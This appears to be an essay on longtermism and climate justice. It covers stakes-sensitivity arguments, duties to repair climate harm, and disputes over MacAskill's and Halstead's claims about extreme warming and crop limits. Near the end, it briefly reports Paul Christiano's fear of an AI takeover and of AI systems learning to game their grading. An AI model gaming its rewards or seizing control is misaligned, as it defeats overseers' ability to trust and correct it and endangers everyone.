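Both assumptions are weak. The model implies that people in the rich country live 2.6 times as long as Ethiopians, but actual life expectancies are around 80 and 65 years, a ratio of about 1.2. The author inferred the cost of saving a life from what governments will spend, assuming that public policy is roughly rational. If saving a life costs $13 million in the rich country, the model implies a cost of about $500,000 in Ethiopia, 125 times the cost of saving one with bednets. A donor who can buy bednets has no reason to use the higher figure. The author, too, guessed that improving near-term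 welfare is a better guide to the long-run future than economic growth.

But the model does support Torres on one point, because its verdict in favour of the poor depends on prices. In the rejoinder to Balwit, Torres argued that a theory has gone seriously wrong if only contingent facts about cost stop it from favouring people in rich countries. They compared it to a theory that forbids killing babies only because circumstances happen to make it a bad idea. The comparison is too strong, since choosing whom to save is not killing, and even people who believe in equal rights may accept that the nurse should go first. Torres is right, though, that the standing of the global poor shouldn't depend on the price of a bednet. Whether longtermists can protect that standing in some other way depends on the questions of justice that Beckstead set aside.

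### Whether high stakes can override a duty to repair harm

In their 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill go beyond the claim that far-future effects matter most to how good an action is. They argue that people ought to act accordingly, even if morality is about more than good results. Their argument has two premises:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply, and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
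2. These conditions hold in the most important decisions people face today.

A side-constraint is a rule against doing something even to bring about a good result, such as the rule against torture. A prerogative is a permission to favour one's own life and projects. Greaves and MacAskill point out that both often give way as the stakes rise. Few people agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and in wartime people lose many of their ordinary freedoms. But Greaves and MacAskill deny that the long-term good would justify atrocities, and suggest that the most serious constraints may be close to absolute.

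Greaves and MacAskill never discuss duties to repair harm. Such a duty requires someone to do something for particular people, so it is neither a side-constraint, which forbids certain acts, nor a prerogative, which permits them. They say their second premise is clearest when someone is deciding where to give a fixed charitable budget, but money owed for climate damage isn't part of that budget.

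A longtermist could extend the argument to say that high stakes override debts as well. In an emergency they sometimes do. Someone who spends the rent on getting a dying stranger to hospital has done nothing wrong, but still owes the rent and can pay it next month. The stakes in the far future, however, will be just as high next month. If 10¹⁴ future lives outweigh the debt once, they will outweigh it every time it falls due, and the people who lost their homes will never receive anything.

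Other critics reject the first premise altogether. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh argues that the duty to help others is inherently limited, so nobody has a general duty to make the world go as well as possible. *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her objection and answers it with an example. A person's finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. Lifting the finger without pressing would be indecent, even for someone devoted to the cause of music. If the button would instead avert a genocide, it would be indecent to press another one that supports the arts. These cases count against a very relaxed view of the duty to help. But the post concedes that its principle covers only cases without serious side-constraints, and neither the stranger nor the arts has a prior claim on the person at the button,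 so the example doesn't address the case of a debtor.

Another objection concerns adding up small benefits. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, examines the same step from what is best to what one ought to do. A commenter on the post credits him with the idea that a huge total may make an outcome much better without giving anybody a strong reason to bring it about. Reducing extinction risk slightly does very little for any one future person, however many of them there are. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same is true of voting, joining a protest or cutting one's carbon footprint, each of which can still be a duty. But the residents of the Maldives are identified people, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many such people.

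Floris challenges the premise of Belfield's defence that future people are the moral equals of people alive now. Floris argues that future people whose existence is sufficiently probable have rights in the present as "expected persons", but that these rights are less stringent than those of people who already exist. This view rules out strong longtermism but is compatible with the milder view that the long-term future is a key priority, and it allows some rights of future people to override some rights of people today. Philosophers who think that all persons have equal standing, whenever they live, will reject Floris's ranking, but they needn't accept strong longtermism. *Longtermism and Its Limits* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that many people reject strong longtermism because they have weighty duties to their fellow citizens, and mentions fairness,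 equality and respect for rights as other possible limits.

Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, are more hopeful that the two sides can agree. They find the conflict between longtermism and justice less obvious when examined closely, and they argue that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals. That makes the question of repair harder to avoid, since states are the main debtors for past emissions. But one of their examples of how institutions persist suggests a way to pursue both aims. Former colonies still struggle with dysfunctional institutions that the colonisers installed, and repairing that damage could also have ripple effects, perhaps large ones. It might still do less for the far future than spending the same money on pandemic defence, but people who are owed repair can claim it without first proving that it would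 do as much.

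## What We Owe the Future and the dispute over climate risk, 2022–2026

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which presented longtermism to general readers. Earlier critics had mostly disputed how longtermists weigh harm that humanity would survive. The book started a further argument about whether longtermists had the science right on what humanity would survive.

### What MacAskill and Halstead concluded

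MacAskill called decarbonisation "a proof of concept for longtermism." Cutting emissions helps people thousands of years from now and reduces deaths from air pollution today. It also leaves coal in the ground, which survivors of a later collapse might need to rebuild industry. He treated clean-energy work as a benchmark for judging other long-term projects.

In his chapter on collapse, MacAskill considered a worst case he thought improbable, in which people eventually burn all the fossil fuel they can recover. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser 2022) reprints the passage. MacAskill wrote that warming of 7 to 10°C would do enormous harm to poor farming countries in the tropics, and that this would be "a colossal injustice" because they had contributed least to the problem. But he found it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse." Temperate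 regions would suffer less, he argued, richer countries could adapt, and frozen land further north would become usable. He guessed that farming would survive even 15°C of warming, because the heat "would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions."

John Halstead, who researched climate change for the book, wrote a companion report of several hundred pages, *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023). He estimated how much carbon people will emit, how much that will warm the planet, and what effects the warming will have. Under 2022 policies, he expected warming of about 2.7°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. If people burned all the recoverable fossil fuel, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5°C.

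Halstead thought humans could not cause runaway warming. Models suggest that it would take a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, and he calculated that there isn't enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach that level. He worried more that warming would change cloud cover. In some models, passing 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times the present level, changes it so much that the planet warms by another 8°C within years or decades, on top of the 5°C it would already have warmed by then. He thought hundreds of millions of people might die in that case, but he struggled to construct a plausible scenario in which concentrations rose so high. He also built several models to estimate the chance that warming would directly cause human extinction, and could hardly get any of the estimates above 1 in 100,000.

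Halstead also treated climate change as a risk factor, something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. In the most plausible route he found, failed harvests set off civil conflict, which then draws in neighbouring states. He thought this could contribute to war between India and Pakistan or India and China, but he could not see warming doing much to cause one between the United States and either Russia or China. A hotter climate would also make it harder to recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic. His best guess for all such indirect risk was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000, which was Ord's estimate in 2020. He admitted that many of the inputs had "essentially no literature" behind them, so the factor of 100 between the two figures is probably more informative than either number.

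### How Halstead tested the limits of farming

Halstead could find no systematic study of how much warming would end farming worldwide, so he made his own rough estimate. He chose a warm and a cold place in each of five big grain-growing regions and assumed that 40°C kills a crop. Then he asked how much warming would push the hottest days past 40°C in at least eight months of the year, leaving too little time to grow most staple crops.

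| Place | Global warming needed |
|---|---|
| Kochi, India | 9°C |
| New Delhi | 10°C |
| Málaga, Spain | 10°C |
| Houston, Texas | 10°C |
| Guangzhou, China | 11°C |
| Calgary, Canada | 15°C |
| Edinburgh | 20°C |
| Moscow | 20°C |
| Yakutsk, Siberia | 30°C |
| Shenyang, China | 31°C |

These figures count against MacAskill's guess. At 15°C, six of the ten places have lost their growing season, and Halstead concludes that warming of that size would destroy agriculture in North America. In MacAskill's favour, 40°C is a cautious cut-off, since the major cereals die at somewhat higher temperatures. With a cut-off of 46°C, those six places would lose their growing season at roughly 14 to 18°C of global warming. But the conversion from local to global warming is questionable. Halstead equates 31°C of local warming with 15°C of global warming in Calgary and with 31°C in Shenyang. He puts his margin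 of error at 6°C either way, and he leaves out drought, pests and the effect of heat on farm workers.

### The Bulletin article

On 22 November 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Torres's article *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*. Torres had sent the book's passage on farming to several researchers. Timothy Lenton, who directs the Global Systems Institute at the University of Exeter, called the claim about 15°C of warming "complete nonsense." He said that a world only 3°C warmer would already face major challenges, as the zones suited to people and crops shifted. The climatologist Michael Mann called MacAskill's argument "bizarre and Panglossian at best", as quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *Is our future to be decided by the people most isolated from reality?* (2023).

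Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilisations at Cambridge, gave the fullest answer. He said that a rise of 10°C would be faster than anything in the geological record, and that billions of people would face lethal heat, billions would probably have to move, and disease would surge. He called it "silly and simplistic" to infer that civilisation would hold together because farming was still possible in some places.

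Lenton's reason doesn't refute MacAskill's claim, because severe disruption at 3°C is compatible with some farming at 15°C. Kemp's objection is stronger. MacAskill had said only that heat would not *directly* cause collapse, but migration, war and failed states would be likelier causes than total crop failure, and his claim mostly leaves them out. Some readers also went further than Torres. In *Longtermists are an existential risk*, a Freethought Blogs post that quotes the article at length, the blogger accused MacAskill of claiming that 15°C of warming would be acceptable. MacAskill had claimed that farming would survive it, and he had called far less warming a colossal injustice.

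Torres also wrote that longtermist work on climate leaves readers with a "rosy picture". A reader replied in the comments with quotations from the sources Torres had cited, including a prediction that many people, disproportionately the global poor, would go hungry, fall ill or lose access to clean water. "Rosy" does not accurately describe that prediction. Torres had better support for saying that these writers think humanity's long-term prospects would mostly survive such harm.

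The article also alleged that MacAskill had never consulted five of the experts he thanked in the book. Halstead replied in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* that the team had approached about 106 experts and had consulted four of those five, and that the fifth had been too busy to comment and was thanked by mistake. The Bulletin had received this answer before publication. It kept the allegation, added an editor's note giving the team's side, and declined to issue a correction. This dispute doesn't settle whether the passage about crops was right. MacAskill had written that his advisers didn't necessarily agree with him, and one of them, who had checked only the material on emissions, later said that the crop science was outside their field.

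### Heat that kills a plant and heat that stops it yielding

The most telling objection to the 15°C guess came from another reader of Torres's article, who had looked up MacAskill's source, *Climate Change: A Risk Assessment* (King et al., 2015). In its chapter on food, the crop scientists John Porter, Manuel Montesino and Mikhail Semenov report that wheat, rice and maize die at 45–47°C. But they also report that 30–34°C at flowering can stop the plants from producing pollen and setting grain, so a rice crop can survive the summer and yield almost nothing.

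Halstead's test used the lethal limit, which is the wrong measure of whether people would eat. The lower threshold also matters at much less extreme temperatures. Porter, Montesino and Semenov calculated how often temperatures would cross it in three places if the world warmed by 4.7°C. For one variety of rice in Jiangsu, in eastern China, the annual chance of at least one such day during flowering rose from almost zero to 80%. For maize in Illinois, it rose from about 1% to between 6% and 40%. Wheat in the Punjab fared better because it could still flower before the worst heat arrived.

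They didn't estimate how much grain farmers would lose, and one hot day need not ruin a harvest. *Crop response to maximum temperature thresholds*, a diagram from the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, shows growth slowing above a critical temperature and the crop failing above a higher one, but extra carbon dioxide or water may raise both thresholds. Breeders could also help, though Porter and his co-authors found little genetic variation in heat tolerance for them to use. Exposure to critical heat is nonetheless rising well below 4°C of warming. *Global crop exposure to critical high temperatures in the reproductive period* reports that 15% of the world's maize area already had five or more days of critical heat during the reproductive period in the 2000s, and projects 31% for the 2030s.

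Halstead did consider crop yields. For 4°C of warming, he relied on studies of whole harvests and concluded that better seeds and methods would very probably leave the world with more food per person than today. For 6°C, he cited yield losses of 20% to 50% relative to a world without that warming. King and colleagues warn that most crop models leave out the sudden damage from heat at flowering, so those estimates may be too low. The error about lethal limits undermines the claim about 15°C much more than the claim that humanity would survive 3°C.

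### "Climate Endgame"

Kemp, Lenton and nine co-authors had made a broader case in "Climate Endgame", published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in August 2022. They argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes of warming, and proposed a research programme on famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and on how one disaster sets off another. One co-author, Goodwin Gibbins, also reviewed Halstead's report.

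Kemp's group and Halstead agree on much of the evidence, including that researchers know little about the effects of very high warming. King and colleagues illustrated this gap in 2015 by counting the temperatures mentioned in an IPCC summary for policymakers. They found many mentions of 2°C and 4°C, one of 5°C and none of anything higher. Halstead thinks the gap matters less now because such warming has become unlikely. Kemp's group replies, in effect, that even moderate warming could have extreme consequences in a fragile world.

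Their methods differ more. Halstead looks for a mechanism strong enough to end civilisation, fails to find one, and assigns a low probability. Kemp's group starts from the outcomes it wants to avoid, works backwards to what could cause them, and offers no overall probability. In the risk assessment by King and colleagues, the environmental scientist Jay Gulledge describes a similar divide between scientists, who usually guard against believing something false, and insurers, who worry more about missing a real danger. Halstead's approach can miss chains of events that nobody has studied. But "Climate Endgame" gives a donor no way to compare warming with a pandemic, since one can tell a bad enough story about either.

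The two sides also define catastrophe differently. Kemp and his co-authors define a global catastrophic risk as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population (now about two billion people), with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, within years or decades. On the longtermist definition, such a loss would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. The two sides could therefore agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about whether climate change should be the top priority.

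Both accounts are grim for poor countries. Halstead expects average incomes to rise several-fold this century, but thinks that many low- and middle-income countries may end up worse off than they are now. He cites models in which 4°C of warming costs about 5% of world output. The world's low-income countries together produce less than 1% of that output, so they could lose all of it and the world total would fall by less than 1%. "Climate Endgame" includes a projection that, with high emissions and fast population growth, about two billion people will live in extreme heat by 2070, many of them in politically fragile states. Halstead writes that "we have a clear moral responsibility not to impose" such harm. He then ranks problems by the greatest possible impact of the next dollar, a standard that does not take that responsibility into account.

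Suppose Kemp's group is right and research eventually shows a one-in-ten chance that warming permanently wrecks civilisation. Longtermists would then have to move climate change up their list of priorities, perhaps to the top. But they would do so for the sake of everyone who might live later, and they would fund whatever reduced the chance of collapse most cheaply. That might be better batteries, or work towards a treaty between India and Pakistan, rather than a sea wall in Bangladesh. If scientists later found that the chance of collapse was tiny, the Bangladeshi claim would move down the list again, even though the flooding and its causes had not changed.

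### The position in late 2026

Projected warming has hardly changed since Halstead wrote. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.3–2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges. Those figures are far below the 7 to 15°C that MacAskill and his critics argued about, but well within the range that threatens the people Torres first wrote about. The Maldives could become uninhabitable even if crops in Edinburgh still grew well.

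80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, has moved further from climate change. In its *Climate change problem profile*, it guessed that climate change's contribution to other existential risks was at most about 1 in 1,000. It thought this made climate change less than a tenth as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war or a pandemic. In April 2025 the charity announced that it would concentrate on the risks of advanced AI.

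In January 2026, MacAskill himself turned against maxipok, which could in principle help the case for climate action. If outcomes between extinction and a splendid future matter, then so does the ten-metre rise in sea level that Halstead expects over 10,000 years. But the revised calculation would still leave out who owes what to whom.

Critics have increasingly made that omission their main complaint. In *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a New Republic reviewer paraphrased MacAskill as treating climate change and nuclear war as "major bummers and bumps on the road." In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary objects to how longtermists rank risks, and also argues that longtermism shields from criticism the political and economic institutions that produce such disasters. On her view, asking where a billionaire's next dollar should go takes for granted the arrangements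 that made the billionaire rich and the farmer vulnerable. This is a serious challenge to effective altruism as politics, but it gives donors no guidance on where to give today.

Torres has also extended the criticism beyond climate. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that longtermism and several related ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. They said the race harms marginalised people now, while its leaders promise to benefit all of humanity.

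### Counting only people alive today

Many people who work on AI risk no longer rely on the size of the future at all. Halstead had already said that his ranking would hold even for someone who cared only about current generations. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, then

0.01 × 8 billion people = 80 million expected deaths,

and nobody in that sum is hypothetical. Some researchers think the danger is much greater and closer. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards systems for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, but for anyone who shares his view, the argument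 needs no trillions of future lives.

A large expected toll doesn't by itself show that money spent on AI safety does more good than money spent elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred AI catastrophes. If each would kill all eight billion people, the cost of saving a life depends on the starting risk:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Cost per life saved |
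|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | $12,500 |
| 0.31% | 25 million | about $4,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | $1,250 |
| 10% | 800 million | $125 |

On these assumptions, AI work is more cost-effective than bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, once the risk exceeds roughly 0.3%. That threshold depends on how many catastrophes $1 billion would prevent. If it prevented one in 10,000, the risk would have to exceed 30%.

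This method can also give large numbers for climate change. The economist Daniel Bressler, another of Halstead's reviewers, estimated in 2021 that a world heading for 4.1°C of warming would suffer about 83 million extra deaths from heat by 2100, slightly more than the expected deaths from a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. He also estimated one extra death for every 4,400 tonnes or so of carbon dioxide emitted. A charity that prevented emissions at $1 a tonne would therefore save a life for about $4,400, close to the cost of saving one with bednets. At $10 a tonne, it would spend about $44,000 per life. Less warming now looks likely, and it would cause fewer deaths.

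Many of the people whose deaths Bressler projects, however, are not yet born. Almost all the victims of a takeover in 2029 would be people alive today, while the worst heat will come in the second half of the century. Counting only people alive today therefore makes climate change look less serious by comparison. This approach avoids the calculations about trillions of unborn people that some critics reject, but most of those critics, including Torres, do care about the people who will be alive in 2090.

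Defenders of climate justice can accept every figure in these sums and still object to using them to decide who owes what. Like the longtermist totals, a figure of 80 million expected deaths leaves out who caused the danger and who bears it, so high-emitting countries still have the same obligations to a Bangladeshi farmer whose land floods. The same reasoning applies to AI, because the farmer has no say over what a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build, and would die with everyone else if Christiano's fears came true. On this view, the companies owe the farmer protection from that risk, and the high-emitting countries still owe the farmer the sea wall.
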